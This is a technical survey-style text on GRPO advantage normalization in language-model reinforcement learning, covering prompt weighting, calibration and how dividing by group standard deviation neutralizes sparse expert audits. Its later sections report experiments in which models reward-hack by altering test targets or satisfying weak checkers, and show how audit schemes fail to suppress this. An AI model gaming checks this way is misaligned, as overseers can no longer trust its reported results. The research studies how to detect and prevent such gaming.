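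$$\hat A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}}.$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, interprets these formulas as an adaptive weighting. At a success rate of 90%, a right completion gets 0.33 and a wrong one −3, so training mostly discourages rare mistakes. At 10% the figures are 3 and −0.33, and training mostly reinforces rare successes. Centring alone already produces the same one-to-nine ratio, with 0.1 and −0.9 at a success rate of 90%. The division multiplies both numbers by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Since this factor is the same for every completion of the prompt, it also multiplies the expected gradient:

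$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-\mu}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\,\nabla\mu.$$

In a small group, the divisor depends on how many completions happened to be right. Suppose this is a fraction $\hat\mu$ of the group, and write $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the average scores of the right and wrong completions. Multiplying out the advantages gives

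$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i s_i = \sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}\;(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

With centring alone, the factor in front is $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its analysis on an identity of this kind, which holds for groups of any size. In groups with both right and wrong completions, the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ averages $\nabla\mu/(\mu(1-\mu))$, whatever the number of right ones. The expected update for the prompt is therefore

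$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}\big]}{\mu(1-\mu)}\,\nabla\mu.$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive an equivalent weight as a sum over the possible numbers of right answers among the other completions. The formula gives these values:

| Success rate | Weight in groups of 8 | Weight in groups of 64 | Weight in very large groups |
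|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

Success rates of 0.1 and 0.01 have the same weights as 0.9 and 0.99. Without the division, every prompt has the same weight, $(G-1)/G$.

The familiar formula $1/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ thus overstates how unequally prompts are weighted when groups are small. In very large groups, a prompt with 99% success has five times the weight of one with 50% success. In groups of 64 the ratio is 3.4, and in groups of eight only 1.4. The smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, which occurs when one completion differs from the rest, so the division multiplies centred rewards by at most about 3, compared with 2 in an evenly split group. At 99% success, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a mistake, and the other groups produce no update. Increasing the group size to get a better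 baseline therefore also makes the weights more unequal.

### The arcsine objective

Since the weight depends only on the success rate, GRPO on 0/1 rewards still follows the gradient of an objective, though a different one from average success. For very large groups Davis and Recht identify it from its derivative:

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{\mu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

Training thus raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\mu}$ over prompts. This function is steep at both ends. Going from 50% to 60% success adds 0.20 to it, while going from 0% to 10% or from 90% to 100% adds 0.64. An update that takes one prompt from 90% to 97% therefore raises the arcsine objective more than an update that takes another prompt from 50% to 60% (0.30 against 0.20 for the prompt concerned), even though it raises average success less.

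*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) identifies the arcsine as the variance-stabilising transformation of a proportion, which statisticians have long used to make estimates from a fixed number of trials about equally noisy whatever the true proportion. This explains where the function comes from, but doesn't give a reason to maximise it.

Another possible objective is the logarithm of the success rate, whose gradient gives each prompt a weight of $1/\mu$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this weighting with GRPO's. At 1% success, the weight is 1 in ordinary policy gradient training, about 10 in GRPO with large groups, and 100 with the logarithm. At 99% success, the logarithm's weight falls to 1.01, but GRPO's is again about 10. A developer who divides by the standard deviation to emphasise hard prompts therefore also emphasises nearly solved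 ones.

For finite groups, Davis and Recht write the objective as a sum of incomplete beta functions, which approaches the arcsine as group size grows. Adding a larger constant to the divisor brings the objective closer to the average success rate.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to average success. With a single prompt, the objectives all rank models in the same order. With many prompts, a model flexible enough to answer everything correctly maximises all of them. Davis and Recht compare the choice to that between two standard classification losses, neither of which is best for every task. The choice matters when prompts compete for the model's capacity, or when training stops before the model has learned everything it could.

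The division also alters the balance between reward and the penalty for leaving the reference model. In Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, each round finds the exact optimum, given the previous round's success rate $\mu_{n-1}$. The new success rate satisfies

$$\frac{\mu_n}{1-\mu_n} = \frac{\mu_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{\mu_{n-1}(1-\mu_{n-1})}}\right),$$

apart from a small constant that Mroueh adds under the square root. Without the division, the exponent would be just $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ = 1 and a reference model that is right half the time, centring alone would stop at 73% success. With the division, the penalty weakens as the success rate moves away from 50%, and the formula takes the model almost to 100%. At DeepSeek's original setting of $\beta$ = 0.04, both versions end near 100%, so the difference matters mainly to developers who use a strong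 penalty.

Mroueh proves that this process always settles at a success rate above the reference model's. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, GRPO raised average success on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K from 21% to 37.5%. Success on problems that the model had never solved hardly changed. The test had no run without the division, so it doesn't show whether dividing helped.

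### Dr. GRPO's objection and experiments

Liu and colleagues call the unequal weights a "question-level difficulty bias". They point out that reinforcement learning programs often normalise advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales every question alike. GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each question, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They argue that this divisor does not belong in the objective, because the gradient of expected reward does not contain it. The argument follows from the policy gradient formula and needs no experiment, but it assumes that average success is the right goal.

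*DisCO* (2025) also finds a difficulty bias in GRPO, but in the opposite direction, with too little weight on very easy and very hard questions. DisCO would give the contrast between right and wrong completions equal weight on every question. In large groups, GRPO multiplies this contrast by $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% success and 0.1 at 99%. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, multiplies it by $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 and 0.0099. Removing the division therefore makes the imbalance worse by DisCO's standard. Weighting the contrast equally corresponds to maximising the average log-odds of success, so the two works again disagree about the objective.

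Liu and colleagues tested their changes by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They evaluated both runs on five mathematics benchmarks. Reward and answer length rose together in both runs at first. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers without reducing reasoning accuracy. They saw the same difference in length when they repeated the comparison on a version of Llama-3.2-3B.

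Neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by length. The main finding concerns length, as Liu and colleagues' separate argument about the length divisor predicts. The experiments therefore show that the division by the standard deviation can be dropped in these settings, but not that dropping it helps.

Their best-known result is even weaker evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, because they report no GRPO run with the same recipe and the test is small. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Dr. GRPO on the harder MATH questions for 27 hours on eight A100 processors, solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the same prompt template, its average over the five benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 51.4%.

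### Other meanings of bias

Two 2026 papers on bias in GRPO measure a different kind of bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies centring without dividing by the standard deviation, and only in groups that contain both right and wrong completions. It compares each completion's centred reward with $R_i - \mu$, the advantage the completion would have if the true success rate were known.

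If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time and each group has eight completions, about 43% of groups are entirely wrong and produce no update. In the remaining groups, the mean reward averages 0.176 instead of 0.1 because each contains at least one success. The baseline is therefore too high, and the average advantage is 0.076 too low. On easy prompts, the error has the opposite sign. Yang and colleagues state that the error vanishes when the average includes all groups.

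Splitting the example by reward shows how it vanishes. A right completion gets 0.7875 on average, instead of the ideal 0.9. A wrong completion gets −0.168 in a mixed group, which is more negative than the ideal −0.1, but it gets 0 when the whole group is wrong, so its overall average is −0.0875. Both averages are seven eighths of the ideal values, which is the same harmless factor of $(G-1)/G$ as before. The expected gradient still points in the correct direction if the program includes groups without an update in the batch average.

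Yang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates each prompt's difficulty from past results and gives more weight to hard prompts. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. The centred gradient was already correct on average, so the improvement is evidence that emphasising hard prompts can help, not that the original estimate needed repair.

They also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error in mixed groups. In the same example, the ideal standardised advantage of a right completion is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Its average in groups of eight is 2.09, because a right completion can get at most $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, which happens when it is the only right one in its group.

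*SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn conversations, first multiplies GRPO's gradient by the true standard deviation, so the prompt weight no longer counts as an error. The remaining bias comes from estimating the mean and standard deviation within the group, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ once groups are large. The table of weights shows that convergence can be slow. At 90% success, the weight is 30% below its limit in groups of eight and 2% below in groups of 64. At 99%, it is still 33% below in groups of 64. Larger groups reduce the bias that SocialRL measures but increase the one that Liu and colleagues criticise.

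### Overconfidence when outcomes are uncertain

With 0/1 rewards and independent completions, the division only makes some prompts count more than others, and the expected update on any one prompt still points towards a higher success rate. This guarantee fails for graded rewards that depend on an uncertain outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies models that estimate the probability of an event. The program looks up whether the event happened, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probability.

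Dividing by the standard deviation can make this reward favour the worse prediction. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction gets a slightly higher reward if the event happens (−0.105 against −0.223) but a much lower one if it doesn't (−2.303 against −1.609), so the 80% prediction is better by 0.125 on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards are. The 90% prediction then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4, and training pushes the model towards it. With centring alone, its average advantage is −0.063, so training correctly discourages it.

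Dividing by the group standard deviation distorts the advantages because the divisor varies with the outcome. All completions in a group are scored against the same outcome, and once the model leans towards high probabilities, their rewards differ much more when the event does not happen. The division shrinks these large, informative differences more than the small ones. Bereket and Leskovec give an approximate formula that divides the "happened" and "did not happen" parts of the advantage by separate standard deviations. As predictions become more extreme, the penalty for overconfidence is weighted less, which leads to still more extreme predictions. They found a similar distortion when they calculated advantages with a squared-error reward instead of a logarithmic one.

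They first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each category with its own random event rate. The "language model" was a table of adjustable parameters that chose among 99 answers, from 1% to 99%. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after predictions are sorted into ten bins. With division by the group standard deviation, the model ended up answering 1% in categories with true rates below one half and 99% in those above.

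The second test trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments with CRISPR, a tool for altering genes or their activity. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. Training used groups of four, and the test set contained interventions that the model had not seen. In the results, AUROC measures how well predictions rank events above non-events, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking:

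| Data and method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR, GRPO with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CRISPR, GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The accuracy column measures only whether the prediction fell on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the failure. RLOO and PPO, which do not divide by the group standard deviation in these tests, had calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.038 on the CRISPR data. Changing the clipping threshold made almost no difference in the synthetic test, so clipping was not the cause.

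This tests the division more cleanly than the Dr. GRPO experiments do. All the CRISPR models were trained without dividing by completion length, so the two GRPO runs differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late checkpoint as the others to see where it would converge. Stopping earlier, as one might in practice, could have given a smaller error.

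Random grading does not always cause this reversal. If each completion receives a 0/1 reward with independent noise, the calculation behind the prompt weights still applies and the direction on each prompt stays the same. The reversal can occur when chance changes the spread of rewards in the group and the size of those rewards matters. Rewards that depend on other completions can also cause it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses a bonus for diverse answers, under which training should settle on a mixture of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted the predicted mixture by up to 0.19 in probability. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the shifted predictions, for groups of four and eight.

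### The division as an adaptive step size

The main theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation is that it speeds up training. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) start from the standard rule that an optimiser should take smaller steps where the curvature is high, meaning the gradient changes quickly, and larger steps where it is low. They prove that, near the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is the standard deviation. Making the step size inversely proportional to this bound therefore divides the gradient by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

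Under their assumptions, the guaranteed rate of convergence improves if 2.5 times the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 1. The average standard deviation must therefore be below 0.4, its value at a success rate of 20% or 80%. This condition is easy to meet because the model's answers to many prompts in a typical training set are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the quantity ended at 0.28 on easy problems and 0.45 on hard ones.

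The proof applies to a simplified model. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, the program has exact values for every gradient and success rate, and the probabilities come from a single trainable layer on top of fixed features. The proof also assumes that learning one prompt neither helps nor harms another. This last assumption is central to the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. If prompts are independent, a larger weight on one only makes the model learn it sooner, but if they compete for the same parameters, the weight also determines which prompt the model learns at the expense of others.

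Ge and colleagues measured the interaction by comparing the gradients of different prompts during training on GSM8K. The gradients were nearly perpendicular at first but became increasingly related. They therefore proposed a second method, IS-GRPO, which has a stronger guarantee that does not require independence. It selects prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation. In very large groups, a prompt with 99% success has five times the weight of one with 50% success but enters the batch a fifth as often. These effects cancel the difficulty weighting on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of average success.

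Their experiments do isolate the division. They compared GRPO's usual divisor with one standard deviation for the whole batch and with no division, keeping the group-mean baseline and the optimizer the same. All runs used groups of eight. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on GSM8K, and the last row is a 7-billion-parameter model tested on its own training problems. Each figure is a percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

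| Test | Each group's standard deviation | Batch-wide standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy problems (1.5B) | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| GSM8K, hard problems (1.5B) | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| MATH, level 2 (1.5B) | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| MATH, levels 1–5 (7B) | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

In the smaller models, dividing by each group's standard deviation beat no division by 2 to 4 percentage points. Every method used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the learning rate did not favour division. The batch-wide divisor, which gives all prompts in a batch the same scale, produced between a third and a half of the gain, so reweighting prompts can account for at most the remaining 1.1 to 2.6 points.

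The gain from division disappeared in the last row, where the model could already solve 68% of the problems before training. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% there, against 86.1% without division, and each figure varied by about 0.6 points between runs. But in a single run on harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 6 points higher on AMC, another American mathematics competition, with GRPO's usual divisor than with none, and about 2 points higher than with the batch-wide divisor. Ge and colleagues conclude that division helps when many prompts of differing difficulty remain unsolved.

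Their theory explains the gains only in part. In the theory, the weight of a nearly solved prompt can grow without limit, but in groups of eight the divisors of two mixed groups differ by a factor of at most 1.5. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, also largely cancels any constant factor common to all gradients. The benefits at 1.5 billion parameters therefore came from a mild reweighting. In groups of 64 the divisors can differ by a factor of four, so the division could have a considerably larger effect, good or bad, than in these experiments.

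## Dividing by the group standard deviation when one completion is audited

In a fully graded group, every completion contributes to the standard deviation. But when an expert has checked only one completion and the program has entered zero for the others, the standard deviation depends only on the audited reward. GRPO then divides that reward by a fixed multiple of its absolute value, which leaves only its sign. The results below follow from the formulas, and training experiments have tested only a few of them.

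### How the size of the reward cancels

Let $Y$ be the number that the program records for the audited completion. This is $R$, or $R/p$ with inverse-probability weighting. The other $G-1$ entries are zero, so the group mean is $Y/G$. The centred reward is $(G-1)Y/G$ for the audited completion and $-Y/G$ for each of the others. The variance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{(G-1)^2Y^2}{G^2} + (G-1)\frac{Y^2}{G^2}\right] = \frac{(G-1)Y^2}{G^2},$$

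and the standard deviation is $|Y|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing by it gives

$$\hat A_{\text{audited}} = \operatorname{sign}(Y)\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{other}} = -\frac{\operatorname{sign}(Y)}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

In a group of eight, the advantages have a magnitude of 2.65 for the audited completion and 0.38 for each of the others, regardless of the size of the expert's nonzero reward. An entry of 100, which gave advantages of 87.5 and −12.5 with centring alone, now gives 2.65 and −0.38, the same as an entry of 1 or 0.1. Inverse-probability weighting therefore has no effect here, because dividing a reward by its audit probability changes its size but not its sign.

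*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) derives the same result for groups in which the model answers a question in one completion and abstains in all the others. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) proves that $\sqrt{G-1}$ is also the largest advantage any completion can have in a group of $G$. A lone audit therefore always gives its completion an advantage of the largest possible size, whether the expert found a minor error or a fatal one.

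Programs that use the sample formula, with $G-1$ in place of $G$, get a standard deviation of $|Y|/\sqrt{G}$ and slightly smaller advantages:

| Group size | Audited / others, population formula | Audited / others, sample formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 8 | 2.65 / 0.38 | 2.47 / 0.35 |
| 16 | 3.87 / 0.26 | 3.75 / 0.25 |
| 64 | 7.94 / 0.13 | 7.88 / 0.13 |

Many programs also add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation. This multiplies both advantages by $\sigma/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, about $0.33|Y|$ in groups of eight. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used $10^{-6}$ with one training library and $10^{-4}$ with another. At the larger value, an entry of 1 loses 0.03% of its advantage, and an entry of 0.0003 loses half. The constant therefore matters only if the developer has scaled rewards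 to be tiny, or if the expert's verdict is exactly zero, in which case the group produces no update.

### Training follows the expected sign

Putting these advantages into the update for a group whose audited completion is number $J$ gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i s_i = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(R_J)}{\sqrt{G-1}}\,(s_J - \bar s).$$

With centring alone, a single weighted audit gave $R_J(s_J - \bar s)$. The division has replaced the reward with its sign and a constant. If the expert picks the completion uniformly at random, the expected update is

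$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(R)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(R)] = P(R>0) - P(R<0).$$

Training therefore raises the probability of a positive verdict minus the probability of a negative one, without accounting for how good or bad the outcomes are. This can favour the worse of two behaviours.

Suppose a coding model can solve a task in two ways. Behaviour A is a shortcut that nearly always works but occasionally destroys data. Behaviour B is a careful method that often causes a slight delay. The model cannot predict how either will turn out.

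| Behaviour | Possible rewards | Mean reward | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 with probability 0.95, −100 otherwise | −4.05 | 0.90 |
| B | +1 with probability 0.6, −0.1 otherwise | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Let $a$ be the probability that the model chooses A. The gradient of expected reward is $(-4.05 - 0.56)\nabla a = -4.61\,\nabla a$, so training with centring alone makes A less likely. The gradient of the expected sign is $(0.90 - 0.20)\nabla a = 0.70\,\nabla a$, so training that also divides by the standard deviation makes A more likely. Raising the penalty for lost data from 100 to a million would not change the second gradient.

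In *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, Gupta (2026) found the same reversal in a setting without audits. An agent chooses between an action that always earns 0.9 and a call to a tool that earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. To save money, the training system runs the tool once per group and reuses the result for every completion that calls it. Each group then contains a single draw of the tool's outcome, and the expected update follows the tool's probability of beating 0.9 minus its probability of falling short, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the tool, although its average reward is only 0.8.

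Gupta's exact calculations also show that larger groups solve the problem only when each call to the tool gets its own result. In that case, dividing by the standard deviation still favours the tool in groups of eight (an expected update of +0.11) but correctly discourages it in groups of 64 (−0.08), because the standard deviation of many independent results is nearly constant. When all calls share one result, the expected update is +0.28 in groups of eight and +0.30 in groups of 64. Centring alone gives about −0.02 in all four cases. A group of 64 with one audit resembles the shared case because it still has only one verdict.

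Che and colleagues describe the reversal in a scoring rule that developers use to discourage models from making things up. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-\lambda$, and declining to answer earns 0. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 82% for a penalty of 4.5. In groups with a single attempted answer, the division turns every penalty into a penalty of 1, so the threshold falls to 50%. At a 70% chance of being right, answering has an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65, but an expected sign of +0.4. Che and colleagues confirmed the formula by listing all possible groups for various penalties. Their training runs, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, reproduced a different problem with the rule, in which the model drifts towards refusing questions it could still answer.

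*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) defends normalization by arguing that relative ranking matters more than absolute reward, so GRPO tolerates errors in a reward model that mostly ranks answers correctly. This defence is reasonable when the reward model has scored the whole group, but a single audit ranks one completion against entries that nobody has checked. Rankings also aren't enough to choose between gambles. In a direct comparison, A beats B 38% of the time, when A succeeds and B does not, and loses only 5% of the time.

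### Which reward scales are safe

If every reward is +1 or −1, each reward equals its sign, so the expected sign equals the expected reward and no reversal can occur. With equal audit probabilities and one audit per group, all recorded rewards have the same size. The group standard deviation is then a constant, about 33 for groups of eight and a 1% audit rate, so adjusting the learning rate can offset the division.

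Rewards of 1 and 0 also avoid the reversal, since their expected sign is the success rate $\mu$, but an audited failure then produces no update. Whether this is a drawback depends on how often the model succeeds. If the size of a completion's score is unrelated to its reward, and both schemes are rescaled to the same expected gradient, the noise from one audit is proportional to $\mu$ with 0/1 rewards and to 0.25 with ±1 rewards. To reach the same noise level, a model that is right 90% of the time needs 3.6 times as many audits with 0/1 rewards as with ±1 rewards, while one that is right 10% of the time needs 2.5 times as many with ±1 rewards.

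On any one prompt, a reversal requires at least three different rewards. If every outcome earns either +1 or −100, the expected sign still rises with the success rate. But normalization still removes the size of the penalty across prompts, so a prompt with a failure penalty of 100 gets no more weight than one with a penalty of 1.

Marks from 1 to 5 are worse than any of these scales. Every mark is positive, so if unaudited completions get 0, a lone audited completion has an advantage of 2.65 whether it earns the lowest mark or the highest. The expected sign of the mark is 1 whatever the model does, so its gradient is zero and lone audits would add only noise.

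The developer can fix this by entering a middle value for unaudited completions, because the sign depends on whether the audited mark is above or below the fill value. If every completion starts from $f$ and the audited one receives a weighted correction, the same algebra gives it an advantage of $\operatorname{sign}(R-f)\sqrt{G-1}$. With $f = 3$, marks of 4 and 5 give a sign of +1, marks of 1 and 2 give −1, and a mark of 3 produces no update. Training then raises the chance of a mark above $f$, regardless of the margin.

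The choice of $f$ can therefore determine which behaviour training favours. If the model uses A and B equally often, its average reward is −1.745. Setting $f$ to this average makes both outcomes of B count as positive, since −0.1 is above −1.745. The expected signs are then 0.90 for A and 1.00 for B, so the preference switches to B although no reward has changed.

Dividing by the group standard deviation also removes most of the benefit of a good fill value. With centring alone, a fill value of 0.9 lowered the noise factor from 0.90 to 0.09 for the prompt with 90% success, because common successes then counted for little. After the division, successes and failures count equally, and the factor falls only to 0.25.

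### Unequal audit probabilities

Inverse-probability weighting also stops correcting for unequal audit probabilities. In the earlier example, where an expert checks 5% of short answers and 1% of long ones, the program records 20 for a correct short answer and 100 for a correct long one. In a group with a single audit, dividing by the standard deviation turns either entry into an advantage of 2.65. Correct short answers get this advantage five times as often as correct long ones, as they would without weighting.

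When audits are rare, training therefore closely follows the average of $p(o)\operatorname{sign}(R)$, where $p(o)$ is the audit probability of completion $o$. This can reverse a preference even with the otherwise safe ±1 rewards. Suppose an automatic monitor flags suspicious outputs, and experts audit 5% of flagged outputs and 1% of the rest. Flagged outputs are right 60% of the time and the rest 90%, so their average rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying by the audit probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010 for flagged outputs and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the rest. Training would favour flagged outputs because experts audit them more often.

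### Corrections to a proxy reward

When every completion has a proxy reward, the other entries are no longer all equal and the cancellation is not exact. It remains close, because a weighted correction is usually much larger than the differences between proxy scores. Suppose an automatic test passes four of eight completions and fails the other four. The standard deviation is 0.5, so passes have an advantage of +1 and fails −1. An expert, who audits each completion with probability 1/50, then finds that one of the four passes is wrong. Its corrected reward is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49, the group mean is −5.75 and the standard deviation is 16.35:

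| Completion | Recorded reward | Centred reward | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass that the expert rejected | −49 | −43.25 | −2.64 |
| Each of the other three passes | 1 | 6.75 | 0.41 |
| Each of the four fails | 0 | 5.75 | 0.35 |

After the division, the correction of 50 becomes an advantage of −2.64. Suppose the test wrongly passes one completion and makes no other errors in the group, so auditing the others changes nothing. The wrong completion goes unaudited 98% of the time, with an advantage of +1, and gets −2.64 the other 2% of the time. Its average advantage is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as it would without audits. With centring alone, the average is 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 43.25 = −0.375, the same as under a full audit. With the division, the average becomes negative only when the audit probability reaches about 30%.

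The table also shows that the audit nearly removes the test's effect on the advantages. Passes and fails differed by 2 in advantage before the audit and differ by 0.06 after it. With centring alone, the difference is 1 with or without an audit. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that, in general, the differences between the other advantages shrink to zero as one reward in a group becomes more extreme. They propose limiting the influence of the extreme value, which makes sense if it is an error in the reward model. But an audited reward is extreme because it stands for many unchecked completions, and limiting it would reduce the influence of the most reliable reward in the group.

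The same compression also occurs with a second audit. Suppose the expert checks two of eight completions and finds rewards of +1 and −100, while the other six are entered as zero. The catastrophic completion gets an advantage of −2.65, and the approved one gets 0.40, barely more than the 0.37 each unaudited completion gets.

The audit also does not increase the weight of the group as a whole. After the division, squared advantages always sum to $G$ unless all rewards are equal. A group with an entry of −49 therefore has the same total as the unaudited groups around it, even though the weighting was meant to make one discovered error count as fifty.

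### Experiments with partial and noisy rewards

Li, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, training Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and write the test for its own solution. It can cheat by changing the target in the solution file. A simple check runs the model's test, and a stronger one compares the expression with the original numbers and target. Training started from a model that already cheated in about 25% of its completions and ran for 40 steps, each with 32 groups of eight completions.

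The program sent each completion that passed the weaker check to the stronger one with probability 0.28 and applied a weighted correction to detected cheats. A pass normally earned 1.2, and a detected cheat was recorded as −5.94, so that cheating would average −0.8. Cheating fell to 0.82% of completions in the last ten steps without division by the group standard deviation, but levelled off at 19.06% with it. Only one run used the division, but two further runs without it also ended below 1%.

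Li, Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation for a group of four cheats and four honest failures. They measure the push towards cheating by adding the cheats' advantages and dividing by the group size. This push is +0.468 without audits and −0.468 if the stronger check examines every pass. With random audits, weighting and division by the group standard deviation, it averages +0.016, which is close to zero. They also prove that this average returns to the unaudited value as the audit probability approaches zero. Repeating their calculation with a 1% audit probability gives about +0.44, or 95% of the push without audits. Their experiment had roughly one audit per group, whereas a 1% rate gives one for every twelve or thirteen groups of eight, so the failure should be worse where experts are scarce, though nobody has tested this yet.

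The division had one apparent benefit in this experiment, which was higher accuracy. At the end of the run, 42.5% of completions were correct with the division and 38.7% without it. A full audit with the same penalty, which avoids the noise of random selection, reached 48.1% with almost no cheating. Large weighted corrections seem to reduce accuracy, and capping them may limit that loss, though it also lets cheating persist. However, a four-point difference is weak evidence when it comes from one run of each method.

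Li, Wang and colleagues also ran unweighted random audits in a programming task based on LeetCode problems, checking a third of passes. Passing earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a detected cheat −2.5. The cheating rate ended at 46% to 56% in three audited runs, compared with 53% in a run with no audits. This isn't evidence against dividing by the standard deviation, because centring alone would also have rewarded cheating, which earned 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 = 1.52 on average, well above the 0.5 for an honest failure.

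Partial audits can work if the correction is never divided by the group standard deviation. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two. With plain GRPO, the model satisfied the checker 99.4% of the time but was correct 2.2% of the time. They then used audits to estimate which parameter changes make cheating more likely, and added a correction to the update in the opposite direction. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted completion and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. They did not test the same audits with division by the group standard deviation, so it is unknown how much avoiding that division contributed. When Li, Wang and colleagues tried an adapted version of the method on Countdown-Code, cheating rose to 65%.

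Work on noisy verifiers covers a milder case. With 0/1 rewards and zero fill, a 1% audit is equivalent to a verifier that misses 99% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training with the division moves in the right direction if the two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.99. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that correcting the rewards for known error rates restores the true gradient when advantages are centred but not divided by the standard deviation. With the division, the method must also adjust for the effect of noise on the standard deviation. Its corrections improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. Both papers use two-valued rewards, so neither can show the loss of magnitude.

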